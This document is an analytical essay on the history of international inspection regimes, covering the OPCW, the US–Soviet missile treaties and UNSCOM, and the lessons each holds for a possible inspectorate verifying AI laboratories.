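Who is banned from the team depends on which state signs the request. A British inspector could join a team that visited China at the United States' request. If Britain made the request, an American could join unless China had already objected to that person. China could prevent this by rejecting every American in advance, and the United States could do the same with Chinese inspectors. Neither government could easily reject the citizens of every state friendly to the other, because too few inspectors would remain.

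The accusing state may also send an observer, whom it names in its request. Under Article IX of the convention, the observer may be a citizen of the accusing state or of a third country. The inspected state should normally accept the observer but may refuse, in which case the refusal goes into the final report.

The observer arrives at about the same time as the team and may recommend lines of inquiry, which the inspectors can follow or ignore. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of what they do and find. The observer may stay in contact with the accusing state's embassy throughout and may enter the site only as far as the host allows.

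So a rival national may well still be present as an observer, with no power over the report. This is a sensible defence against false clearance, because a government that distrusts the inspectors can hear from its own citizen which questions they failed to ask. It does not protect against leaks, since the observer's job is to report to the accuser. A state hosting an inspection of an AI laboratory would probably keep the observer out of the rooms that mattered, which the OPCW's rules would allow.

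### A procedure no state has used

No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW, and no request has come to light since. States have used milder measures in the disputes of 2026. In March, France joined in asking the Executive Council to obtain clarification from another state, a step short of an inspection, as the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records. Russia sent the organisation about 40 notes in three years alleging that Ukraine had used chemical agents, though it could have demanded a challenge inspection there at any point in that time. In November, Russia was still negotiating a visit by OPCW experts, which its representative hoped would take place in 2027, according to Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026).

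The Council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, so governments have probably held back from making requests for other reasons. An accuser has to identify a site and explain its suspicion, which may reveal how its spies work. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish, and the accused state looks innocent even if it is violating the convention. The accused state can also respond with a request of its own.

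Governments have preferred ad hoc missions, many of them at the invitation of the country where the incident took place. The Secretariat has carried out such missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. They have given OPCW staff a lot of experience in investigating attacks, but not in entering a site that a hostile government wants to keep closed. Governments have therefore accepted the ban on the two parties' citizens as a written rule, but nobody knows how well a team chosen under it would perform.

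The timetable would also need to change for AI. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands, and may then wait up to 108 hours before letting inspectors inside the perimeter. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. Traces of a nerve agent can survive such a delay, and inspectors may watch the exits for vehicles while they wait. An AI developer could stop a forbidden training run and delete the records within minutes, without a vehicle leaving the site.

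### Protecting trade and military secrets

Chemical companies feared that inspectors would learn their processes, and armed forces feared visits to bases that had nothing to do with chemical weapons. Negotiators responded with a separate Confidentiality Annex, which is as binding on states as the convention's main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

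Under this annex, staff may request only the information they need and may not pass it to unauthorised people, even after they leave. Each employee signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. Many chemical processes are still valuable after five years, but AI methods go out of date much faster, so most of the secrets an AI inspector learned might lose their value before a similar agreement expired.

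A state must also receive 30 days' notice before any employee is cleared to see confidential information about it. For inspectors, the designation list serves as the notice. The rule also covers headquarters staff, though the annex gives the state no veto over them. An AI inspectorate that kept its best specialists at headquarters might adopt the same rule, so that each rival state would at least know who could see its data.

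The Director-General investigates suspected breaches of confidentiality, can discipline staff and, like the head of the IAEA, can waive an inspector's immunity in a serious case. Under the convention, the OPCW is not liable to companies for what its employees leak. Western officials had argued over liability for leaks when they discussed the IAEA's inspectors in 1960. A Confidentiality Commission hears disputes over breaches that involve both a state and the OPCW. The commission held its annual meeting in October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), but it is not publicly known to have settled a dispute.

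These penalties apply after a leak, while managed access is meant to limit what inspectors could leak. During a challenge inspection, the host may clear away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It may ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation.

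The rules also bar inspectors from seeking or recording clearly irrelevant information, and require them to discard anything that later proves irrelevant. The accuser, the accused and the Executive Council receive the findings, while the detailed evidence stays with the Secretariat in a protected appendix. An AI inspectorate with Americans and Chinese on its board could copy this arrangement, although a government would find it hard to act on an accusation without seeing the evidence.

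The chemical test is probably the most useful precedent. An instrument can detect a banned substance without revealing the rest of the recipe, and engineers might build software that checks a training record in the same way. But turning off the computers would defeat an AI inspection, because the inspectors have come to examine them. And if only one inspector is admitted, nobody else on the team can confirm what that inspector saw.

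Part II also includes rules to stop inspectors from leaving something behind. The Secretariat keeps custody of approved equipment, and the host may check it at the border and refuse anything that does not match its description. The host may also escort the inspectors everywhere, as long as this does not delay them.

### The seven-year limit

Like the IAEA, the OPCW normally limits its professional staff, including inspectors, to seven years. Governments wanted posts to rotate among nationalities and to avoid a permanent bureaucracy. The limit also brings in people who have recently worked in industry or the armed forces.

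The organisation loses a good deal of experience because of the seven-year limit. If everyone served the full term and departures were evenly spread, about a seventh of the inspectors would leave each year, and the average inspector would have three and a half years in the job. In its 2025 update, the OPCW complained that the limit makes it hard to keep the right balance of technical specialities and affects training and preparations for challenge inspections. Staff who know how to dismantle old weapons safely are not easy to replace now that states have destroyed their declared stockpiles and few people do such work.

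Member states have begun to relax the rule. In November 2024 the Conference allowed the Director-General to rehire former inspectors. In March 2025 the Executive Council extended this to other posts subject to the limit, in exceptional cases and for up to another seven years. The Secretariat reports that the returning inspectors have noticeably improved its work. The claim is believable, though the Secretariat has an obvious interest in making it.

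Rehiring may divide inspectors' loyalties, because someone who goes home, works for a ministry and hopes to return may try to please both employers. Short terms of service also produce more former inspectors who know other countries' secrets. If a post is refilled every seven years, four people will have had access over 28 years, rather than one person serving a full career. For AI, recent technical knowledge may justify that risk on the most specialised teams, but there is less reason to rotate the people who count chips.

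### The operation against the headquarters

In April 2018 the OPCW was involved in two investigations that mattered greatly to Russia. One concerned the nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. The other concerned a suspected chemical attack in Douma, a Syrian town held by rebels fighting the government of Bashar al-Assad, Russia's ally.

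On 13 April, Dutch military intelligence stopped four men next to the OPCW's headquarters and identified them as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. According to the Dutch account, they had travelled on diplomatic passports and parked a hired car by the neighbouring hotel, with equipment in the boot for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network from outside. The Netherlands put them on a plane to Moscow the same day and made the case public in October. It also said the men had planned to go on to a Swiss laboratory that analyses samples for the OPCW.

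Russia denied any attack. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the visit routine and not secret, and his ministry accused Western governments of spy mania. The Dutch account is much better supported. Dutch authorities displayed the equipment and passports, and American prosecutors charged the same four men, along with three other officers, over a wider hacking campaign.

Russia was a member of the OPCW, and its citizens were eligible to work there, yet it apparently thought it worthwhile to send hackers. Perhaps it had no source in the right office, or wanted documents that no single employee could see. In either case, excluding Russians from inspection teams would not have prevented the operation. An AI inspectorate would hold secrets from both American and Chinese laboratories in one building, which would make its network a better target than any inspector. It could reduce this risk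 by leaving the most sensitive records at the inspected sites.

### The Douma dispute

The attack on Douma took place on 7 April 2018. According to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020), a Syrian government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder onto the balcony of an apartment building, killing about 43 people and injuring more than 500. The Syrian and Russian governments maintained that rebels and rescue workers had staged the scene.

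An OPCW fact-finding mission visited the town later that month. Its final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The mission's mandate did not let it name the culprit, but how the cylinders had arrived was important evidence of who was responsible, because only the government had helicopters. The mission reported that outside engineers had found the damage consistent with cylinders falling from above.

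Two months later, an internal paper leaked in which Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, concluded that someone had more likely placed the cylinders by hand. WikiLeaks then published a complaint by a second inspector, Brendan Whelan, who had helped draft the interim report. Whelan believed managers had cut out doubts about whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine and about how much the chemical traces proved. Both men said the organisation had sidelined people who had worked on the case in Syria.

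An OPCW inquiry found in February 2020 that Henderson and Whelan had both breached confidentiality. Fernando Arias, the Director-General, said that they were not whistleblowers and could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. He also said that Henderson had only assisted the mission and that Whelan had left the organisation before the mission did most of its analysis. Henderson disputed this account of his role.

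Governments mostly kept to the sides they had already taken. Russia invited Henderson to address a meeting of Security Council members in January 2020, while Western governments defended the report. In June 2018, members had voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, with Russia and China voting against. In April 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, and Russia and China again voted against.

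In January 2023 the OPCW's new investigation team reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people. Russia rejected this finding too. After Assad's government fell in December 2024, medical workers from Douma said its officials had pressured them to deny the attack. The evidence now strongly favours the OPCW's conclusion, but it does not settle whether the organisation's managers treated the dissenters fairly in 2018. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* describes how the Executive Council restored the new Syrian government's rights by consensus in July 2026.

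Neither dissenter was Russian or Syrian, so no nationality rule would have prevented this disagreement. Confidentiality made it worse, because the rules that protect a state's secrets also kept the inspectors' technical argument out of the published report. When the argument leaked, many people assumed the OPCW had been hiding it. An AI inspectorate could let inspectors attach a dissent to their report, with the host's secrets removed. If the OPCW had done this in 2019, Russia would still have used the dissent but could not have presented it as a suppressed discovery.

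### Nationalities, seats and unpaid dues

The Secretariat has around 500 staff from roughly 80 countries. Only citizens of member states may serve, but otherwise the hiring rules resemble the IAEA's and set no national quotas. Governments monitor the balance of nationalities, and the Executive Council's agenda for July 2025 listed both the composition of the staff and the service limit (OPCW, 2025). In its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* later that year, the British government praised the organisation's efforts to widen geographical representation.

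There appears to have been no public dispute over an inspector's nationality in 2025 or 2026. Governments have instead competed for seats on the Executive Council, which governs the inspectors. In November 2026 Russia failed to win a seat for the fourth time running, receiving 46 votes and losing to Poland and Estonia, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). A year earlier it lost to Slovenia, Slovakia and Ukraine, according to *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*, by Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW.

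Russia argues that it has a special claim to a seat on the Council. Its representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, told TASS, a Russian state news agency, that Russia has 37% of the chemical plants that the OPCW inspects in Eastern Europe. He also said Russia was the only country in its regional group that was neither a member nor an associate of the European Union or NATO, which overlooks Belarus. After the latest vote, he complained that states with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the Council (Telyashev, 2026, *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*).

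Many members voted as they did because Russia had invaded Ukraine, and they had good reason to. But a state without a seat has no vote when the Council considers refusals of inspectors or decides whether to stop a challenge inspection. The United States and China would each be unlikely to admit an AI inspectorate if they could be voted off its board.

Choosing a leader has been easier, but still difficult. In 2025 the Council considered eleven candidates and held ten rounds of informal polls before agreeing on Sabrina Dallafior of Switzerland, according to Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW (2025). Her nationality would give her only limited protection if a great power turned against her. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss the first Director-General, José Bustani of Brazil, whom it accused of mismanagement. Bustani believed the real reason was his attempt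 to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the United States was considering war. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he had already been replaced.

Money is now the most urgent problem. In late November, members still owed about €20 million in dues for 2026, close to a quarter of the OPCW's €83 million budget. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the United States owed most of this and that the shortfall threatened the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. Dallafior told the Conference that she had ordered every part of the Secretariat to suspend operational work from 1 December while she reviewed plans for 2027 (RIA Novosti, *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам*, 2026). An AI inspectorate that depended on the United States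 and China for most of its income would be just as exposed, unless both paid several years' dues in advance.

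## INF, START and New START: each side sends its own citizens

Under the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side used its own citizens to inspect the other, and each host assumed that the inspectors would report everything they saw to their own government. Negotiators therefore concentrated on limiting what inspectors could see and made little effort to ensure that they were impartial.

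The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. START I, signed in 1991, and New START, in force from 2011, limited long-range nuclear weapons. The two sides inspected each other's missile sites from July 1988 until March 2020, apart from a gap of more than a year before New START took effect. This is probably the fullest record of nationals of rival states visiting each other's secret military sites.

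### Whom the host could refuse

Section II of START I's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* divides staff into inspectors, who made short visits, and monitors, who lived beside a missile factory and watched what left it. All had to be citizens of the country that sent them, so neither government could use a specialist from an ally. Each government could list up to 400 inspectors and 300 monitors at a time.

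The list gave each person's name, date and place of birth and, if available, passport number. Unlike the OPCW's list, it did not describe candidates' careers, so the host had to rely on its own intelligence service for that information.

The host had 20 days to reply. It could refuse an inspector only if that person was under indictment on its territory, had a criminal conviction, or had been expelled by the host. It could refuse a monitor or a member of the inspectors' flight crew simply by finding the person "unacceptable".

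Moscow therefore could not refuse an American inspector for being an intelligence officer, unless it had already caught and expelled that officer. Some inspectors could well have been intelligence officers. According to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official American history (Harahan, 1993), the first American inspectors included former military attachés to the Soviet Union. Attachés openly collect information about the host's armed forces as part of their job.

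The two nuclear rivals accepted a much narrower right to refuse inspectors than the IAEA and the OPCW give their members, partly because a host that already regards every inspector as the other side's agent gains little by choosing among them. Each side also wanted its own best people to get in, and could hardly demand that while remaining free to exclude the other's.

### Why monitors were easier to refuse

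The obvious explanation is that monitors stayed longer. The American government argued in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* that inspectors raised fewer counter-intelligence concerns because they would spend less time in the country and have less freedom to move around. A monitor who spent weeks in a factory town had time to study the place, make friends and perhaps recruit someone.

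Length of stay cannot be the whole explanation, though, because aircrew came only briefly and the host could refuse them as freely as it could refuse monitors. Aircrew and monitors were fairly easy to replace. A different pilot could fly the plane without affecting the inspection, and many people could learn to measure railway wagons at a factory gate. Fewer people knew how to check a missile's warheads, and a host that could exclude them at will could have crippled the inspections. This is an inference from the rules, but it fits all three groups.

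The INF Treaty also counts against the simple explanation, because it required the host's agreement to each short-visit inspector and listed no grounds for withholding it. START I therefore took away a power hosts had held over inspectors, more than it gave them a new one over monitors.

Once the host had accepted a monitor, it could demand a recall only because of an indictment, a conviction, an expulsion or a breach of the inspection rules. It could not reject the monitor for being observant, as a state can with an IAEA inspector.

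An AI agreement could make the same distinction, letting hosts freely refuse people who stay near a data centre for months but limiting refusals of scarce specialists who come for a day. However, the scarcest AI specialists are also the ones best able to remember and reuse a laboratory's methods, whereas inspectors did not learn how to build a missile by counting its warheads.

The limits on the lists also helped the FBI, which checked the background of every proposed Soviet inspector and monitor. Moscow could amend its lists only once every 21 days, adding no more than 30 inspectors and 25 monitors each time, so the FBI had at most 55 new people to check every three weeks.

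New START kept most of these rules, according to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Inspectors still had to be citizens of the inspecting country, but each list now held at most 300 of them, and each side could change its list only once every 45 days. The treaty added one ground for refusal, which let the host reject someone it had previously had removed from the list for breaking the inspection rules.

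| Treaty and role | Names on the list | When the host could refuse a new name |
|---|---|---|
| INF inspectors | 200 | Host had to agree; no grounds specified |
| INF resident monitors | 200 | If "unacceptable" |
| START I inspectors | 400 | Indictment, conviction or earlier expulsion |
| START I resident monitors | 300 | If "unacceptable" |
| START I aircrew | No limit | If "unacceptable" |
| New START inspectors | 300 | As under START I, or earlier removal for breaking the rules |
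| New START aircrew | No fixed limit | If "unacceptable" |

New START had no resident monitors. Instead, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before new solid-fuelled missiles left a factory. American satellites could then look for them.

### Controlling what inspectors saw

The host's escorts met the inspectors at the airport and stayed with them until they left. Under New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the escorts decided how and where the inspectors travelled. Inspectors could speak to the host's other staff only through an escort, which made it hard to draw a careless remark from a technician. The inspectors had a right to contact their embassy, but on equipment that the host provided and controlled.

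Escorts examined the inspectors' equipment every time it entered the country, to make sure it could do only what the inspection required. A device on the agreed list was presumed harmless, but the host could still object that somebody had modified it. Only the host could operate a camera. If inspectors could not resolve a question about an object or building, they could ask the host to photograph it, and each side kept a copy of the photograph with the report.

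Inspectors could look only where a missile or another item covered by the treaty might fit. They could measure a container, but if it was too small, they had no right to see inside. This rule protected almost everything else on a base, from papers to electronics. It would protect much less in an AI inspection. A cabinet full of chips is bulky, but a single valuable chip fits in a pocket, and a stolen model fits on a disk.

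The most sensitive part of a New START inspection was the count of re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. The host could cover each cone before inspectors saw the front of the missile. Inspectors then counted the covered shapes, so they learned how many there were but very little about their design. If the host declared an object non-nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

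None of these rules stopped inspectors from telling their own government what they had learned, since that was the point of sending them. New START forbade them to disclose it publicly without both governments' consent, even after they left the job. Each host in effect assumed that its rival would learn whatever the inspectors learned, and tried to make sure that this information would be harmless.

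False reports were a smaller problem, since both sides certified the measurements as they were taken. If an inspector broke the rules, the escort could complain to the team's leader and, if that failed, write a statement into the report, to which the leader could add a reply. Inspectors had the same right to complain about escorts. Later readers in both capitals could see what each side had claimed at the time.

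Inspectors also had most of the legal protection of diplomats. The host could not arrest them or read their papers, and only the government that sent them could waive their immunity from prosecution. If the host believed an inspector had abused these privileges, START I provided for consultations, after which the sending government had to prevent a repetition. Resident monitors' living quarters and offices, except the operations centre, were also protected. During the START I negotiations, the two sides agreed that this protection extended to adjoining attics and basements, presumably to prevent the host from hiding microphones there.

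### One inspection from notice to report

To inspect a Russian missile base under New START, the United States had to notify Russia at least 32 hours before its team landed, but did not yet have to name the base. Up to ten inspectors then flew to one of two agreed airports. They wore civilian clothes, and at least two had to speak Russian.

American embassy staff and Russian escorts met the inspectors. Within four hours of landing, the team leader handed over a note naming the base and the type of inspection. Within another hour, the base had to stop moving missiles and anything large enough to contain one. It also had to stop opening silo doors and working on warheads.

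An escort told the team leader how many deployed missiles were at the base. If more than half were away, the team could inspect the base, choose another site served by the same airport, or go home without using up one of the year's inspections. This prevented Russia from wasting an American inspection by sending most of its missiles out on exercise.

Russia had up to 24 hours to get the team to the base. The team then received a briefing of no more than an hour, mostly about safety and the layout of the site. After that, the team leader could divide the team into groups of at least two inspectors.

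The American inspectors chose a deployed missile, and the Russians prepared its front section for viewing and covered the cones. The Americans could take as long as they needed to count the cones and compare the total with the number Russia had declared. They had up to 24 hours to check the non-deployed missiles and launchers, which some of them could do while others counted warheads. Both sides then completed the report and attached any photographs, complaints and replies. Unless the team went on to another site, it had to leave Russia within 24 hours of returning to the airport.

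The base could therefore have about 25 hours' notice before an inspection began. This was tolerable for missiles because a satellite might see a crew driving one away. An AI inspectorate that gave similar notice would need recording devices already running inside the building, since a developer could delete its records before the team arrived.

Each country could make 18 such visits a year, ten to bases with deployed weapons and eight to other facilities. By the time inspections stopped in March 2020, the two countries had carried out 328 between them. Nine full years at 36 a year would give 324, so both governments evidently used their whole allowance, even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

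### Preparing American sites

The United States had only a few months to get ready for Soviet inspectors in 1988. The INF Treaty opened 31 American sites to them in the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. The job of managing inspections went to the Defense Department rather than the government's small agency for arms control, partly because the Joint Chiefs of Staff worried about Soviet inspectors on American bases.

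The department set up the On-Site Inspection Agency, which sent American inspectors abroad and escorted Soviet ones. The FBI director chose one of the agency's deputy directors, Edward Curran, who was responsible for counter-intelligence. The agency's head, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, had served as an attaché in Moscow and spoke fluent Russian. He personally selected the team leaders. Because they would be out of direct contact with Washington during an inspection, he wanted people whose judgement he could trust.

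In April Lajoie began mock inspections at all 31 sites. Senior colleagues had asked him to postpone them, but he refused because the Senate might approve the treaty within weeks. American officers played the Soviet inspectors, spoke Russian and worked from the real site diagrams. Most sites held the exercise twice, and escorts stayed with the mock inspectors throughout. Robert Yablonski, an air force officer who took part, recalled that it was in the country's interest to make its mistakes before the real inspections began. Harahan reports that Soviet inspectors held similar rehearsals at their own sites.

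The rehearsals showed base commanders what inspectors were entitled to see, and therefore what they could keep hidden. They also got staff used to the idea of letting a Soviet officer onto the base. The Pentagon later created a permanent programme, the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program, to help military bases and contractors prepare for inspections without revealing unrelated secrets. AI companies would need similar help, and many more of their employees would need training, because a laboratory's sensitive material is spread across thousands of computers.

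Private industry also had to prepare. At Magna, Utah, the Hercules Corporation had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, an American missile banned by the treaty, and still made other motors there. The company fenced off the 185 acres that Soviet monitors would watch and built a special road that large vehicles had to use when leaving. All its employees and senior managers received training on the treaty and on security. Shortly before the Soviets arrived, Lajoie told local reporters that American escorts would always accompany the monitors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more".

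### Americans in Votkinsk, Soviets in Utah

The INF Treaty let each side keep up to 30 people outside one of the other's missile plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. The Americans wanted this because the Soviet factory at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar railway wagons. The surest way to tell them apart was to measure the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

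The United States had no comparable factory, since Hercules had stopped making Pershing motors in 1987. It offered Magna because the treaty gave the Soviet Union an equivalent right. Soviet monitors spent years watching the gate there, though hardly anyone expected a banned missile to come out. They did learn how Americans treated inspectors, and Soviet officials at Votkinsk regularly raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah. If either side mistreated the other's inspectors, its own citizens would soon suffer for it.

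The first teams arrived on 2 July 1988. Neither could enter the factory it monitored, but they patrolled the perimeter, watched the exits and inspected vehicles large enough to carry what they were looking for. At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles left in an ordinary week.

Votkinsk was closed to foreigners (Lifflander 2012, *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*). At first the Americans lived in a hotel in the town, and Soviet escorts took them to the plant by bus for each shift. American policy required them to work in pairs. Within a year, Soviet builders had put up three dormitories, an office building and a sauna for them beside the factory. The Americans held an open house there in June 1989, and more than 200 people came.

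Up to 23 of the 30 Americans at Votkinsk worked for Hughes Technical Services, a subsidiary of an aerospace company, rather than for the government. They included engineers, interpreters, medical staff and cooks, and a military officer remained in charge. An AI inspectorate might also have to take engineers from private companies, but those engineers might need to read a competitor's code, while the contractors at Votkinsk never entered the factory.

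The Soviet monitors lived in apartments in Salt Lake City before moving to a new complex with a swimming pool and tennis court in the suburb of West Jordan. Curious local people sent them invitations, and the monitors spoke to clubs and business groups, attended sports events and answered questions at a Unitarian church. American escorts took them to every event, and visits to private homes were forbidden. The treaty also allowed leisure trips only within 50 kilometres of the site and with the escorts' permission.

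These restrictions show that counter-intelligence officers feared a private dinner would let a Soviet officer get to know an engineer with debts or a grievance, out of the escorts' hearing. The same fear applied to Americans living in a Soviet factory town, where the KGB could watch their friendships and look for weaknesses. Working in pairs made it harder to approach one inspector alone, although it was also a sensible way to check measurements.

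It is much less clear what the two countries' security services discovered. Harahan's account of life at the two plants describes no case of spying, but that is weak evidence that none occurred, because the Defense Department and other agencies reviewed the book before publication and might have removed such a case. A failed attempt to recruit someone could also have ended with someone being quietly sent home. Still, the missile inspections never produced a public spying scandal like the later one over the UN inspectors in Iraq. Scott Ritter, who had been one of the first Americans at Votkinsk as a young Marine officer, was at the centre of that scandal.

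### A dispute over a machine

The most serious confrontation at Votkinsk was over CargoScan, a large X-ray machine that the INF Treaty allowed the Americans to install. It could measure the second stage of a missile still inside a railway wagon. By January 1990 American experts considered it ready to use. In late February Soviet officials raised objections about its storage of images on magnetic tape, the safety of its X-rays and its operating procedures. The concern about the tapes was understandable, since a stored image might reveal more about the SS-25 than the length of one stage.

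On 1 March a wagon carrying a missile came out of the factory. The Americans measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviets did not agree that the scanner was ready. Both sides let the wagon wait in an American building while their governments discussed the dispute. On 9 March the Soviets announced that the wagon was leaving and that more would follow unscanned.

The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, declared that his government had been denied its treaty rights. He had the wagon photographed and asked the Soviets to open the missile's canister, which they did. Two more wagons left that day after being inspected by hand but not X-rayed. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks they agreed on technical changes, and by the end of the month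 the X-ray machine was in use.

The Soviets wanted to know what the machine recorded and who would keep the recordings. Nobody seems to have claimed that a particular American was spying or that a different operator would have solved the problem. American and Chinese officials could easily have the same argument over software that reads training records, even if they had already agreed on who would run it. Having trained people from both sides on site helped, because they could check the wagons by hand while their governments negotiated. The treaty also let the Americans open the canisters of eight missiles of their choice each year, so smuggling out an SS-20 always carried some risk of discovery.

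American monitors remained at Votkinsk, first under the INF Treaty and then under START I, until December 2009.

### How the inspections ended

In March 2020 the United States and Russia paused New START inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and both expected to resume them. By the time the United States tried to do so in the summer of 2022, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft and tightened their visa rules.

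On 8 August 2022 Russia announced that it was temporarily withdrawing all its facilities from inspection. It argued that restrictions on flights, visas and payments stopped its inspectors from reaching the United States while Americans could still travel to Russia. The American government replied that its sanctions did not prevent Russian inspectors from coming.

The Russian complaint had some merit, because an inspection aircraft needs permission to cross other countries, and allies of the United States controlled much of the route. But Russia applied the treaty's exemption to every site at once. According to the American analysis of New START, the two sides had intended it for exceptional cases, such as when a base was hit by a natural disaster or was being used in an unrelated military operation. Russia could have responded more narrowly by asking for guaranteed flight routes and keeping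 its own bases open in the meantime.

Russia then postponed a meeting, due to begin in Cairo in November, where the two sides were to discuss resuming inspections. In January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections. On 21 February President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, though his government said it would continue to respect the treaty's limits on weapons.

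Putin's main argument was about the war in Ukraine, not flights. Ukrainian drones had struck Russian bomber bases in December, and he accused Western countries of helping with the attacks. He said it was absurd for them to ask to inspect such sites while seeking Russia's defeat. Iran raised a similar objection in 2025.

As part of a staged response, the United States stopped sending Russia most of the notifications the treaty required in June 2023 and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew. No further inspections took place before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump had declined to extend its limits and called for a new treaty instead.

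Distrust of individual inspectors played no visible part in this. Russia did not object to particular Americans on the list, and the United States revoked the visas of the whole Russian staff at once. Other disputes under the treaty were about equipment rather than people. For example, Russia complained for years that it could not confirm the United States had permanently converted some of its bombers and submarine launch tubes.

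Third-country inspectors might have avoided the 2022 dispute, since they could have reached both countries on ordinary flights through neutral states. But they could not have answered Putin's 2023 objection as long as their findings went to Washington. The two countries' inspections of each other had survived thirty years of mutual suspicion because each government wanted access to the other's bases more than it feared opening its own, but by 2023 this was no longer true of Russia.

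## UN inspections in Iraq: experts on loan and the spying scandal

The inspectors who searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s served the United Nations, but their own governments chose most of them and paid their salaries. This got experts to Iraq quickly, but it gave the UN little control over people who also worked for their governments. In 1999 newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders, and by the end of that year the UN had replaced the whole inspectorate.

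After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work, and the Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the rest. Iraq had once used the IAEA's rules to keep out inspectors of most nationalities, but after its defeat it had no such veto over UNSCOM's inspectors.

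### Why governments lent the staff

The UN had no regular budget for the inspections. In the *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (Krasno, 2001), UNSCOM's spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, recalled that governments supplied and paid the professional staff, while the UN paid only support staff such as accountants and secretaries. An inspector from the British army, for example, stayed on army pay and received about $100 a day from the UN for a hotel and other local costs. Buchanan had already left the British Foreign Office when someone there offered him the post at the government's expense.

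UNSCOM's cash came first from frozen Iraqi assets and then from donations, mostly from Gulf states. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who was its first chairman, spent much of his time asking for money. From 1996 UNSCOM received 0.8% of the proceeds of Iraq's UN-supervised oil sales, which eventually exceeded its spending. Lack of money therefore explains why UNSCOM began borrowing experts, but not why it continued to do so until the end.

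UNSCOM also borrowed experts because its work was expected to be too short to justify building up a permanent staff. A spokesman for the United Nations (1999) recalled that the job should have taken three to six months, though by then it had gone on for eight years. Expertise was also scarce, because most of the people who could recognise a weapons plant had learned to do so in the defence laboratories of a few countries, and only governments could release them. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) quotes Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, as saying, "The Red Cross doesn't have chemical weapons experts."

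### How a team came together

Analysts in New York planned each mission, and UNSCOM asked governments for the experts it needed. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996), which draws on Tucker's time as an inspector, lists the main suppliers of specialists as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, New Zealand, Russia, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not on the list, although it had a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, to which UNSCOM reported.

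Teams had from three to more than 50 members. They met in Bahrain for training, received a blue UN certificate to use in place of a passport, and flew to Iraq, typically for two weeks. They then returned to Bahrain, wrote their report and disbanded.

UNSCOM told the experts it borrowed neither to seek nor to accept instructions from any government. Ekéus told the Boston Globe that they also had to sign a contract promising never to reveal what they found to their governments or the public (Lynch 1999, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*). UNSCOM could do little to enforce either rule. Crossette reported that it had no means of checking the experts. Soon after a mission they were back at work for the government that had sent them, and their superiors could ask what they had seen.

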